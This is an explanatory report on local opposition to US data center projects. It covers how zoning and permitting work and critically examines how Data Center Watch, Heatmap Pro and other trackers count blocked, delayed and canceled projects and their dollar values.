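# Local opposition to US data centers: what the reports of blocked and delayed projects show

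## How does a data center get approved, and where can residents intervene?

A data center is a building or campus full of computer servers, with its own power supply and cooling. Companies have proposed thousands of new ones in the United States since the AI boom began in late 2022, and residents in many places have organized to keep them out. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, an early national count of projects that met this resistance, covers the period up to March 2025. Data Center Watch and Heatmap Pro, the research service of the climate news outlet Heatmap, published further counts in the winter of 2025–26. Interpreting these counts requires some knowledge of how a project gets permission to build. Local authorities make most of the permitting decisions, as Data Center Watch points out, so even a White House that wants data centers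 has limited power to get a county board to approve one.

### How big is a data center?

Servers and other computing equipment use half or more of a data center's electricity, and cooling uses much of the rest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2025). The industry therefore usually states a data center's size as electrical power, in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A steady 100 MW would supply about 80,000 US households. Industry analysts call a facility "hyperscale" when it draws more than about 100 MW and holds at least 5,000 servers. Most hyperscale facilities serve a few very large companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, called "hyperscalers".

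AI has made data centers much larger still. At the end of 2024, the data centers under construction in North America totaled 6,350 MW, a record at the time, according to an industry estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. By November 2026, a single campus that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 MW, roughly a sixth of that total. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives this figure and notes that the city of San Diego averages about 800 MW. Microsoft plans to reach about 2,263 MW at a site in Wisconsin in 2028. These numbers cover only the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads add about a fifth at a hyperscaler's site, so two megawatt figures for the same campus can differ and both be correct.

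### Who proposes them?

Some large technology companies buy land and build for themselves, but the applicant is often a specialist developer. According to Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series*, the developer usually sets up a single-purpose company that buys the land, borrows to build, and leases the finished facility long-term to one or more hyperscalers. This keeps the project's liabilities separate from the rest of the developer's business. It also means that a zoning application can be in the name of a company nobody in the county has heard of, without identifying the eventual user.

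Then there are the speculators. Pascus (2026), in *Rise of the Data Center ‘Wildcatters’*, describes entrepreneurs who tie up land, try to secure electricity for it, and sell the package to a developer or a hyperscaler. They have no tenant when they start. Curt Holcomb, of the real estate firm JLL, told Pascus that empty rural land worth $2 a square foot three years earlier could be worth $25 once it had power and water. At those margins most of the sites can fail. One broker summed up the thinking as ten bets, of which two have to hit. (A speculator's project may therefore die for reasons that have nothing to do with the neighbors.)

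Many power requests in Texas may be such bets. One broker, Holcomb, estimated that wildcatters accounted for half of the state's large power requests, and put total requests at over 400 GW, on a grid of about 100 GW. Walton (2026) reported in August that the state's grid operator would audit hundreds of data center proposals by December 10 before it resumed connecting large users.

### The usual sequence

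The order below is typical. Steps overlap, and state law changes who holds which power.

| Step | Who decides | Does the public get a hearing or a vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Site search | The developer, in talks with state and local officials | No |
| Land option | The developer and the landowner | No |
| Power request | The utility, under state and grid rules | Rarely on the request itself; new power lines or substations can bring hearings |
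| Tax negotiation | The legislature for state tax breaks; a council or development board for local ones | Usually a vote by officials in an open meeting, after private talks |
| Public announcement | The developer and officials | No |
| Rezoning or special permit | An elected council or county board, sometimes an appointed zoning board | Yes: public hearings, then a vote by the board |
| Site plan | Planning staff or a planning commission | Varies; staff review often has no hearing |
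| Construction permits | Local building officials; state and federal agencies for air, water and wetlands | Rarely on local permits; comment periods on some others |
| Construction | The developer and its contractors | No |

Even where the table has a yes, residents themselves seldom cast the vote. They speak, and officials decide.

### Before the announcement

Companies commonly ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) before they discuss a site, and the project then goes by a code name. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and a colleague found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 Virginia data center projects, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Bisnow, a real estate news outlet, reports the figure as 25 of 31 local officials surveyed. Companies say they need NDAs to protect trade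 secrets and negotiate freely. The chief executive of Applied Digital, a publicly traded developer, said that a planned campus is inside information under securities law, and that an NDA keeps officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules. Secrecy also helps a company bargaining with several counties at once, since none of them can see what the others have offered.

Much of this secrecy may be unnecessary. West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana attracted a $10 billion data center without NDAs, Michigan Public reported, and posted the land appraisals, the water and power agreements and the signed deal on its website. Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments.

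Meanwhile, the developer takes an option on the land, which is a paid right to buy it later. An option costs far less than buying the land and keeps competitors from buying it while the developer works on the rest of the project.

The biggest requirement is power. The developer asks the utility whether it can serve the site, and the utility studies its lines and substations and requires payment up front. In Texas, according to Pascus, an applicant pays $50,000 per megawatt just to learn whether a site will qualify, or $15 million for a 300 MW campus. A construction executive told him that utilities around the country were quoting dates of 2030, or more realistically 2033, for supplying power. A wait that long can end a project before any resident has heard of it. The federal government has mostly stayed out of this step. Latitude Media reported that in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory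 Commission declined to take jurisdiction over reforming the process and instead ordered regional grid operators to justify or revise their own rules.

Data centers can get tax breaks from both state and local governments. State exemptions are usually already in law, so a project only has to qualify. Virginia's sales tax exemption saved data center companies $928 million in fiscal 2023, according to *Data Centers in Virginia*, a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission. Local governments negotiate their own terms with developers. New Albany, Ohio, gave a developer a 15-year, 100 percent property tax abatement in return for stormwater work, scholarships and cultural programs, according to the National League of Cities' *Community Strategies to Address Data Center Development and Operation* (2025). Elsewhere, a developer may agree to make fixed payments in place of property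 tax.

Many commitments can therefore be in place by the time a data center is announced. Miklian (2026) argues in *Data Center Constructions in the United States* that these commitments give the developer and the officials who backed it reasons to defend the site and to move quickly before resistance forms. A council that hears objections before granting approval is still deciding whether to have the data center at all. If it hears them afterwards, it has its own decision to justify, and discussion shifts to the terms of the project.

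### By-right and discretionary approval

The next step depends on the zoning map. A local ordinance divides land into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. *Getting It Right* (2026), from the Southern Environmental Law Center, gives the clearest account of how this works for data centers. The law center is an advocacy group that wants more public review. Its report focuses on Virginia law, but the group expects most other states to have similar options.

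If the zoning district lists data centers as a "by-right" use, the developer needs no vote. Planning staff check the application against written standards, such as those for height and distance from the property line. If it meets them, the local government can't refuse it. No hearing is required, and elected officials may not know about the project until staff have approved it.

If the district lists data centers as a "special" or "conditional" use, the developer needs a permit specific to that site. If the district doesn't list them at all, the developer has to ask for a rezoning, which moves the land into a district that does. Both routes are discretionary, meaning that officials may say no to a project that meets every written standard. In Virginia both usually run through the same stages:

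1. The locality publishes a notice in a local newspaper.
2. The planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation.
3. The governing body holds its own hearing and votes in public.

The recommendation isn't binding; Data Center Watch lists a Texas project that a city council approved against its zoning commission's advice. What officials can require depends on whether the project needs a special permit or a rezoning. A Virginia board can impose conditions on a special permit, such as a cap on water use, without the applicant's consent, as long as they are related to the project's impacts and roughly proportional to them. In a rezoning, the board has to rely mostly on commitments the applicant volunteers.

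A discretionary project is easier to stop because it stays illegal on the proposed site until a majority of the board votes for it. Opponents know the hearing date in advance, and where the board is elected, its members will need their votes later. Hearings can also run long, and a postponed vote delays the developer. A by-right project is already allowed, so opponents have to get the rules changed before the developer's rights are fixed, for instance through a moratorium (a temporary ban on applications), or find a legal flaw and sue.

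Sources differ on whether by-right or discretionary approval is more common. *Establish Conditional Use Permits*, a guide from the advocacy group AI Now Institute, describes by-right approval as current practice in many jurisdictions. In *Data center development* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper tells developers that large campuses typically need a rezoning, a special permit or some other discretionary review. Both can be true, because a single building may fit in an existing industrial district, while a campus of several hundred acres often has to go on land not zoned for industry. Many old zoning codes also don't mention data centers, so staff may have to decide whether one counts as a warehouse.

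Local governments have been restricting by-right approval. Fairfax County, Virginia, still allows it in some zones but requires special review for data centers above 80,000 square feet in industrial districts and 40,000 in commercial ones. JLARC gives 250,000 square feet as the typical size of a data center, so most new ones would need the review. Neighboring Loudoun County has ended by-right approval in most circumstances, but some parcels still qualify under older zoning. Amazon applied in July 2026 to build four buildings there by right, according to Data Center Frontier's *Navigating Virginia’s Data Center Boom* (2026).

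### After the vote

After a rezoning, a developer still needs approval of a site plan, which covers matters such as traffic, drainage and noise, and then grading and building permits. Reviewers at this stage mostly check whether the design follows existing rules, so residents can improve a project more easily than they can stop it. State and federal agencies may also review a project, for example if it would affect protected wetlands or draw heavily on a river. But the Southern Environmental Law Center notes that developers can often design projects to avoid these reviews. The agencies also tend to decide after the local vote, and they are further from the people affected. The group concludes that local zoning is usually a community's best chance to influence a project and sometimes its only one.

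Getting approval for a data center can take longer than constructing the building. A chart in the Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) lists 12 to 24 months for a rezoning in Maryland, another 12 to 18 for a preliminary plan, and one or two for a building permit. JLARC estimates that a single building takes about 12 to 18 months to construct. A developer who can build by right skips the rezoning, which saves a year or two.

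### What does a project's announced value measure?

News reports and opposition counts usually give a project's size in dollars as well as megawatts. The dollar figure is the total the developer says it will invest if it builds everything it has planned, sometimes over several phases. At the time of a rezoning vote, the developer doesn't yet have most of that money. Construction lenders first want clean title and documented commitments for power and water, and Foley & Lardner expects that a developer will generally need contracted power before it can sign a tenant or close its construction loan. By the time of the vote, the developer has spent money mainly on option payments, utility deposits, and fees for lawyers and engineers. These expenses can be large. One investor told Pascus that a formal power commitment now takes hundreds of millions of dollars.

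The totals are also hard to compare. Epoch AI (2025) puts the typical cost of an AI data center at $29 billion per gigawatt, or about $8.7 billion for a 300 MW campus, but Data Center Watch lists a 300 MW proposal in Virginia at $3 billion. The most likely explanation is that some developers count only the buildings and electrical equipment, not the servers that a tenant will install later. Some of the reported values are also estimates.

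National pipeline figures add up the planned spending on individual projects. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* puts the total at about $3 trillion for 3,146 US projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. If a county board turns down a $3 billion project, the developer loses its deposits, its fees and perhaps two years. It has not spent the $3 billion, and some of that money may go to a site in another county.

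## What did the two reports find, and what do their figures count?

Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update*, published in November 2025, listed 20 US data center projects as blocked or delayed that quarter amid local opposition, and put their combined value at $98 billion. Two months later, Heatmap Pro reported that cancellations after local opposition had risen from 6 in 2024 to 25 in 2025. Heatmap's figures count only cancelled projects, while the $98 billion also includes delayed ones.

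### Data Center Watch's second quarter of 2025

The update covers late March to June 2025, when Data Center Watch found 53 active groups in 17 states campaigning against 30 projects. It classed 20 of them as blocked or delayed, which it gives as 66 percent. In *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain*, Levy (2026) of the Associated Press reports that those 20 projects were in 11 states. The projects' combined value exceeded everything Data Center Watch had recorded since 2023. Its running total of opposition groups reached 188.

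Some of the pressure on these projects came from state politics rather than from residents at zoning hearings. Data Center Watch links the suspension of major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota partly to lawmakers who had begun to question tax breaks for data centers, and Levy mentions state-level pushback alongside local opposition. A developer that stops work because it has lost a tax exemption may still be allowed to build on its site.

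The 66 percent is the share of projects already facing protests that were blocked or delayed, not the share of all planned data centers. Egan, who writes for the market research firm Industrial Info Resources, treated the delayed projects as blocked when he reported in December 2025 that the groups had succeeded in blocking two out of every three. The figure may also be too high, because Data Center Watch finds disputes through local news, petitions, government filings and social media, and a protest that delays a project gets more coverage than one that ends after a single meeting.

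The headline on the update announces a 125 percent surge in opposition, without specifying what rose by that much. Compared with Data Center Watch's first report, the number of groups was up by about a third, from 142, and the dollar total by about half, from $64 billion. (The first report covered roughly two years and the update three months, so the quarterly rate rose far more than that.)

News coverage also made the dates unclear. Egan wrote in December that the update had come out in November, about five months after the period it describes. Levy was still reporting it as the latest data on January 3, 2026. S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026), published on January 29, described the 20 projects as delayed or canceled "in recent months", although the newest event in the count was by then about seven months old. It also rounded their value up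 to $100 billion. Readers who also saw Heatmap's January analysis could easily have thought that it and these stories covered the same winter.

The free summary of the update doesn't name the 20 projects or divide the $98 billion between blocked and delayed projects. Data Center Watch sells the full report for $2,500. Its first report is free and lists every project, so it is the best source for how the organization calculates a total.

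### Heatmap Pro's count of cancellations

Heatmap Pro found 2 cancellations in 2023, 6 in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. Of the 25, 21 came in the second half of the year. Cancellations peaked in the third quarter, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. Together, the projects canceled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 GW, a little over 4 percent of the 106 GW that analysts at the energy research firm BloombergNEF expect US data centers to need by 2035.

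Part of the increase reflects more proposals, as both Gizmodo and Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* point out. Heatmap's researchers replied that cancellations had outpaced other measures of the industry's growth, quadrupling while the electricity used by data centers grew by about 22 percent. This comparison is weak because electricity use reflects data centers that are already running, many of them approved years ago, while only a project still in planning can be canceled after a zoning fight. A better test would divide each year's cancellations by the number of projects then seeking approval.

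Heatmap may also have missed some projects stopped in 2023 and 2024 because it started looking late. In *Data Centers Are the New NIMBY Battleground*, published in September 2025, Heatmap said it had been tracking contested data centers since that spring. It presumably compiled the figures for 2023 and 2024 afterwards, when a small proposal withdrawn in a rural county might have been hard to find. But the first Data Center Watch report lists one project stopped in 2023 and five in 2024, close to Heatmap's two and six. The two organizations may not have found the same projects, and both could have missed the same obscure ones. Still, the similar totals make it unlikely that the jump to 25 is mostly due to better searching.

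The count of 25 may be too low. Heatmap called its early data on contested projects preliminary and probably an undercount. In Indiana alone, an organizer with the Citizens Action Coalition told Levy that more than a dozen projects had lost rezoning petitions. The Sierra Club's Virginia chapter told S&P Global in January that at least four projects there had been canceled in the previous six months. These tallies don't necessarily contradict Heatmap's, because a project that loses a rezoning vote isn't yet canceled if the developer revises its plan and applies again.

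As of January 2026, residents or activists were contesting 99 of the 770 planned data centers that Heatmap knew of, or about 13 percent. That share depends heavily on how many planned projects are counted. A month earlier, Egan reported that Industrial Info Resources was tracking 1,697 active projects due to start construction between 2025 and 2027, and 99 would be about 6 percent of those. The number of contested projects had barely changed since September, when Heatmap put it at almost 100. New disputes may have replaced the ones that ended in cancellation.

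Heatmap's review also suggests that about 40 percent of projects that face sustained local opposition are canceled. CRE Daily applied this rate to the 99 contested projects and wrote that up to 40 percent of them were at risk, but the rate probably describes a different group. If all 99 were still active, adding the 33 projects canceled since 2023 would give 132, of which 25 percent were canceled. To reach 40 percent, Heatmap would have had to leave out many of the 99, most likely because those disputes were new or minor. Excluding them would be reasonable, since a new dispute has had little time to stop a project. But the rate then depends on what counts as "sustained", and opponents are more likely to keep going when they think they can win.

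Most of the cancellations were in counties that voted for Donald Trump in 2024, in states such as Kentucky and Indiana. This is partly to be expected, because large campuses need a lot of land, which is easier to find in rural areas, and rural areas mostly vote Republican. Heatmap found that opposition tends to appear where developers propose and build the most. Determining whether Republican counties are more likely to reject data centers would also require knowing how many projects they approved.

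Texas doesn't fit that pattern, because it has one of the country's largest pipelines of planned data centers but had no cancellations due to local opposition in 2025. CRE Daily reports that most cancellations were in states, including Virginia and Indiana, that are served by PJM Interconnection, the country's largest wholesale power market. Texans did object to some projects, however. The first Data Center Watch report lists one in Fort Worth as delayed, and Heatmap's count leaves out delayed projects.

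### Who publishes the counts?

Both organizations sell information about local opposition to people who finance or build large projects. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, which Levy describes as an AI security consultancy. On its website, Data Center Watch has called itself a boutique research firm and a consulting firm. It monitors activist groups, elected officials and social media so that clients can judge the political risks to a project. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) reported that large language models and human analysts compiled the first report together. More detailed information is more likely to be for sale. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* offers an eight-slide presentation for general audiences and a 36-page analysis with data on each project.

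Heatmap launched Heatmap Pro for clean energy developers and investors, to forecast how much local support or opposition a project would meet. It now covers data centers too. Subscribers get maps of local opposition and risk reports for any US county, along with advice on which messages are most likely to win approval. Its customers are therefore often on the developers' side of the disputes it counts.

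Both publishers have a commercial reason to make opposition look serious, but they also have customers who use the data to choose sites and would notice if a listed dispute didn't exist. Any exaggeration is therefore more likely in the headlines than in the individual entries. For example, the subtitle of the first Data Center Watch report says local activism threatens to derail the US data center boom, while a note further down the page says that "attributing delays exclusively to these factors oversimplifies a complex landscape" and mentions power supply, regulation and market conditions as other influences.

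### What counts as blocked, delayed, canceled or contested?

In its first report, Data Center Watch calls a project blocked when its development has definitively stopped, either because local authorities denied a permit or because the developer withdrew in response to local opposition. It calls a project delayed when something has disrupted the original timeline but the developer is still seeking approval. The disruption can be a lawsuit, a longer review, a temporary denial, or opposition strong enough to make the developer change or postpone the plan.

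If a developer revives a blocked project, Data Center Watch reclassifies it as delayed. If the developer withdraws and then proposes something similar at another site nearby, Data Center Watch counts the second proposal as a separate project and still lists the first as blocked.

Heatmap's articles define its terms more loosely. A canceled project is one that ended because of local opposition. The articles don't explicitly define contested projects, but the September article describes projects "actively fought by local organizers, citizens advocacy groups, and environmental organizations." The wording was broader by January, when Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* referred to nearly 100 projects that faced "at least some form of opposition." A project opposed only by a petition with a few dozen signatures might meet the second description but not the first.

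Data Center Watch also uses "opposition" broadly. The term includes campaigns against transmission lines and other infrastructure that would supply a data center, and campaigns for stricter zoning, new regulations or higher taxes on the industry. Groups that fight new power plants can count too, if their work might hold back data centers in the area. Some groups are a few neighbors with a social media page, and others are chapters of national organizations such as the Sierra Club, with paid staff and money for lawsuits, so the count of 188 groups doesn't show how many people are involved. The first report gives another rough measure, 23 petitions with more than 31,000 signatures since 2022, an average of about 1,350 each.

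Neither organization counts a project as blocked, delayed or canceled if local restrictions deterred the developer from proposing it. By January 2026, Heatmap had recorded more than 60 towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or a restrictive ordinance on data centers.

Heatmap's gigawatts are also hard to compare with Data Center Watch's dollars, because estimates of value per gigawatt differ. The first Data Center Watch report gives both a size and a value for two Virginia projects, and each works out at $10 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, Heatmap's 4.7 GW of canceled projects would be worth $47 billion, less than half of Data Center Watch's $98 billion. At Epoch AI's $29 billion per gigawatt, they would be worth about $136 billion, well above Data Center Watch's figure.

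### The $64 billion, project by project

The first Data Center Watch report covered the 28 states where large US technology companies were planning data centers of more than 50 MW. The researchers worked from May 2024 to March 2025 but recorded some older events, including a deferral from November 2022. They found 16 blocked or delayed projects, which were in seven states according to NewsNation's *Cities starting to push back against data centers*. The table lists the projects by value.

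| Project and developer | Value | Label | Status in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince William, Virginia (QTS and Compass) | $24.7 billion | Delayed | Rezoning approved; opponents suing |
| Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona (Tract) | $14 billion | Blocked | Withdrawn; similar project announced nearby |
| Culpeper County, Virginia (Culpeper Acquisitions) | $12 billion | Delayed | Inactive; no final decision by the county board |
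| King George, Virginia (Amazon) | $6 billion | Delayed | Approved in 2023; new board renegotiating |
| Midlothian, Virginia (Province Group) | $3 billion | Delayed | Approved |
| Peculiar, Missouri (Diode Ventures) | $1.5 billion | Blocked | City removed data centers from its zoning code |
| Chesterton, Indiana (Provident) | $1.3 billion | Blocked | Withdrawn |
| Fort Worth, Texas (WUSF 5 Rock Creek East) | $750 million | Delayed | Zoning approved; site plan still needed |
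| Richmond, Virginia (DC Blox) | $500 million | Blocked | Withdrawn; smaller version planned on the same site |
| Catlett Station, Virginia (Headwaters) | $400 million | Blocked | Withdrawn |
| Alexandria, Virginia (Starwood) | $165 million | Delayed | Initial county approval; state decision on power lines pending |
| Cascade Locks, Oregon (Roundhouse) | $100 million | Blocked | Canceled by the port authority |
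| Santa Clara, California (GI Partners) | $79 million | Delayed | Approved, about five months late |
| Warrenton, Virginia (Amazon) | Undisclosed | Delayed | Site plan approved; opponents suing |
| Burns Harbor, Indiana (Provident) | Undisclosed | Delayed | Withdrawn for revision |
| Manassas, Virginia (Amazon) | Undisclosed | Delayed | Hearing postponed twice |

The disclosed values total about $64.5 billion, with $17.8 billion blocked and $46.7 billion delayed. The projects in Prince William, Goodyear and Buckeye, and Culpeper account for $50.7 billion of that, or 79 percent. If the researchers had missed the eight smallest projects with a disclosed value, which come to $4.8 billion, the total would still have been about $60 billion, but missing Prince William alone would have reduced it to about $40 billion. The average project with a disclosed value was worth nearly $5 billion, but the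 median was $1.3 billion.

Nine of the 16 projects on the list were in Virginia, and they made up 73 percent of its total value. A few very large proposals account for most of a national total like this, so one ruling on the Prince William campus could change it more than opponents' victories in a dozen small towns.

#### Values that don't match

The total is smaller than it would be if every developer had published a full budget. Three projects have no disclosed value and add nothing to it. Amazon was behind two of them, so they may well have been expensive. The $79 million counted for Santa Clara is what GI Partners paid for the property, and a four-story data center would cost much more. Data Center Watch also knew the price of the land in Warrenton, $39 million, but listed that project's value as undisclosed.

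#### Delays at full value

A delayed project counts at its full announced value, however short the delay. In Santa Clara, the planning commission refused a permit in March 2024 and the city council granted it in August. The data center was then about five months behind schedule, and the whole $79 million went into the total. The same rule applies to billion-dollar projects. In Midlothian, the planning commission deferred a $3 billion proposal in July 2024 and the county approved it in October. By March 2025, the main remaining reason to expect a delay was that opponents might fight the substation and power lines the project still needed.

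Seven of the ten delayed projects, including Midlothian, had already won a significant local approval by March 2025. The exceptions were Culpeper, Burns Harbor and Manassas. Six of the seven had disclosed values, which totaled $34.7 billion, more than half of the $64 billion. Some of the seven were still in real danger. Opponents of the Prince William project had gone to court, and the newly elected board in King George wanted to reopen Amazon's agreement. But a reader who sees "$64 billion blocked or delayed" probably doesn't expect most of that money to belong to projects that officials had approved.

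#### Blocked projects that came back

Tract withdrew its $14 billion Arizona project in May 2024. In August it announced another in the Buckeye area, with similar characteristics and the mayor's support, and NewsNation reported that development there was proceeding. Under the rule on nearby sites, the first project still counts as blocked at full value. This describes the original site fairly but is badly misleading as a measure of lost investment, because the region may still get roughly the same data center. Without this project, the blocked total falls from $17.8 billion to $3.8 billion.

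DC Blox withdrew its Richmond proposal in November 2024 and three months later announced a building with a third of the floor area, on a part of the same property that didn't need rezoning. Under Data Center Watch's rule, a revived project should move from blocked to delayed. Its list still has the proposal as blocked, perhaps because the researchers saw the smaller building as a new project.

The two Indiana entries have the same developer, Provident Realty Advisors. It withdrew from Chesterton in June 2024 and from nearby Burns Harbor in October. The first counts as blocked and the second as delayed, because Provident planned to revise its Burns Harbor application. The list may be counting a single search for a site twice.

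Excluding Tract and DC Blox, the blocked projects with no successor on the list are Peculiar, Chesterton, Catlett Station and Cascade Locks. Together they were worth $3.3 billion, about 5 percent of the headline figure.

#### Delayed projects that were worse off than they looked

Some labels understate the damage. Data Center Watch counts Culpeper as delayed, a label meant for projects whose developers are still seeking approval, but it also described the project as inactive in March 2025. If the project was dead, another $12 billion belonged in the blocked column. Bisnow reported in 2026 that a Virginia appeals court had upheld a ruling against the Prince William project. Delayed projects can later be defeated, and a list made in March 2025 couldn't show which ones would be.

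### What "$98 billion blocked or delayed" can mean

Without a list of the 20 projects, nobody outside Data Center Watch and its customers can break down the $98 billion in the same way, but the first report and Heatmap's count allow some guesses.

Most of the 20 projects were probably delayed rather than blocked. Heatmap found 25 cancellations in 2025, only four of them in the first half of the year, and Data Center Watch's quarter falls almost entirely within that half. If the two organizations tracked roughly the same projects, no more than about four of the 20 had been cancelled by the summer. The number could be somewhat higher, because Heatmap's count is a minimum and Data Center Watch may class a withdrawn project as blocked when Heatmap would wait to see whether the developer returns. In the first report, 6 of the 16 projects were blocked, and they accounted for 28 percent of the value.

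A few projects probably make up most of the total again. The average across the 20 is $4.9 billion, almost the same as in the first report, where a handful of giant campuses raised it. A list that Egan published in December shows how much a few large projects can affect the total. Industrial Info Resources was tracking 112 canceled or delayed US projects worth $58 billion, an average of about half a billion dollars each. That was more than five times as many projects as Data Center Watch counted, but they were worth about 40 percent less in total.

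Adding the $98 billion to the earlier $64 billion could count some projects twice. The Prince William project was delayed in March 2025 and still in court that summer, so it could belong in both periods, and Data Center Watch doesn't explain in its public summary how it treats such cases. The total is also unlikely to be precise to the nearest billion. On its page for the second half of 2025, Data Center Watch gives the value of projects blocked or delayed during the whole year as $152 billion in one paragraph and at least $156 billion in another.

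Developers had yet to spend most of the $98 billion, and many were still pursuing the same projects, so the figure doesn't mean that the United States lost that much investment in three months. It also doesn't measure how much would have been built if nobody had objected. Peter Freed, a former director of energy strategy at Meta, told Heatmap that he expected only about 10 percent of the projects then underway ever to be completed, according to Gizmodo. If he is roughly right, many of the 20 projects would have failed anyway.

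The $98 billion measures exposure, meaning the announced value of the projects that hit a serious obstacle during the quarter while people were organizing against them. This is useful to lenders and insurers because a year in court is expensive for them even if the developer wins. The 1,697 projects that Egan described as active at the time were worth slightly over $1 trillion, so Data Center Watch's 20 projects would equal nearly a tenth of them by value and about 1 percent by number.

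Heatmap's count of 25 cancellations is the better guide to the narrower question of how many projects opponents have helped to end. But a cancellation applies only to one proposal on one site, and a developer like Tract can lose a site in May and have another by August.

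## What have later counts shown, and why do trackers disagree?

Counts for late 2025 and 2026 are much higher than the first ones, but trackers often disagree about the same months. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists 75 projects as blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, while Heatmap Pro counted about 20 cancellations. For the third quarter, Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the value of canceled projects at about $130 billion. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, estimated it at about $64 billion, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

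Three other organizations have published counts. Industrial Info Resources counts every canceled or postponed data center it knows of, whatever the cause. Sightline Climate, a data firm, had nine canceled projects in its database in February 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) covers the first six weeks of 2026.

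| Period | Tracker | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed amid local opposition | 48 | $152 billion or $156 billion |
| January to mid-February 2026 | Uptime Intelligence | Canceled, with opposition a key factor | 4, plus 4 at risk | – |
| On file in February 2026 | Sightline Climate | Canceled for any reason | 9 | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed amid local opposition | 75 | $130 billion |
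| First quarter of 2026 | Heatmap Pro, earlier series | Canceled after local opposition | About 20 | $41.7 billion |
| On file in April 2026 | Industrial Info Resources | Canceled or on hold for any reason; planned start 2025–2027 | 186 | $97.7 billion |
| January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | Relae | AI data centers stopped or stalled by opposition | 46 | $137–172 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed amid local opposition | 45 | $68 billion |
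| On file in July 2026 | Industrial Info Resources | Canceled or on hold for any reason; planned start 2026–2030 | 353 | $205 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Relae | AI data centers stopped by opposition | 16 | $64 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Heatmap, October series | Canceled after sustained local opposition | – | $130 billion |
| 2026 up to early October | Heatmap, October series | Canceled after sustained local opposition | – | At least $260 billion |

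### More projects, but smaller ones

Data Center Watch has two totals for 2025, and $156 billion is probably the one to use. Its lead researcher, Miquel Vila, gave Egan that figure in April for *Data Center Opposition Growing Across States* (2026), and Fortune (2026) attributed it to him again in May. The $98 billion from the second quarter makes up more than 60 percent of either total.

Vila also told Egan that the group had recorded one affected project in 2023 and 15 in 2024. These add up to the 16 in its first report, so the 48 for 2025 probably all date from late March or after, with 20 in the second quarter and 28 in the second half. If so, the 28 were worth about $58 billion, or $2 billion each, compared with $4.9 billion each for the 20 from the second quarter.

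The first quarter of 2026 set a record for the number of blocked or delayed projects. Data Center Watch says the quarter roughly matched all of 2025 in scale, but that is a loose summary, since it had 56 percent more projects and their total value was about a sixth lower. It also called the surge a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the next quarter's count was 45 projects worth $68 billion, down 40 percent in number and nearly half in value.

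The 45 projects were still more than double the 20 of a year earlier, so one weaker quarter doesn't show that the surge was temporary. But their total value was about 30 percent lower, and the average had dropped to $1.5 billion. Opponents may now be taking on smaller proposals, or more of the projects may have no published value and so add nothing to the total. A couple of giant campuses in the 2025 figure could also account for much of the difference.

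The fall itself has some plausible explanations. State lawmakers filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and the uncertainty may have held up projects that moved again once legislative sessions ended. Some developers may also have stopped applying in places likely to refuse them. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local governments that adopted moratoriums before receiving an application. In June, Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year ban after Google proposed a data center in a neighboring town across the Minnesota border. A ban like that can lower the number of blocked projects by keeping developers away.

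TechSpot also reports that the 45 projects were more than half of the large developments Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. Like the 66 percent from spring 2025, this figure isn't a share of all new data centers.

The number of opposition groups also barely grew in the second quarter of 2026. Data Center Watch had counted 188 by mid-2025. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the number rose from 396 to 833 during the first quarter of 2026, and by the end of the second quarter it was 843. Vila said that new groups were still emerging, so others may have disbanded or dropped off the list after their local dispute ended. Petition signatures kept growing, but one petition against a project in Tennessee accounted for more than a third of the quarter's signatures on Change.org.

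### Why Heatmap's dollar total jumped

Heatmap's January review measured cancellations mainly by number and megawatts. Heatmap Pro later valued the first quarter's roughly 20 cancellations at $41.7 billion. In October it published a new series with far larger totals, compiled from public records and financial information. By its count, projects worth at least $260 billion had ended in 2026 after sustained local opposition, with about half of that value lost between July and September. The third-quarter total exceeded that for all of 2025.

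The first-quarter figure of $41.7 billion doesn't fit well with Heatmap's new series. Subtracting the third quarter from the $260 billion total leaves about $130 billion for the first half of the year. If the first quarter were still $41.7 billion, the second would be about $88 billion. That is more than the $68 billion Data Center Watch found for the same quarter, even though its count includes delays and Heatmap's doesn't. More likely, Heatmap revised the first quarter after finding more cancellations or values it had been missing. It describes the October figures as previously unpublished and larger than other estimates. The change in method probably accounts for part of the apparent tripling in cancellations over six months, from $41.7 billion to $130 billion.

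The comparison with 2025 is safer, since Heatmap presumably valued projects the same way in both years, but recent projects may be better documented than older ones.

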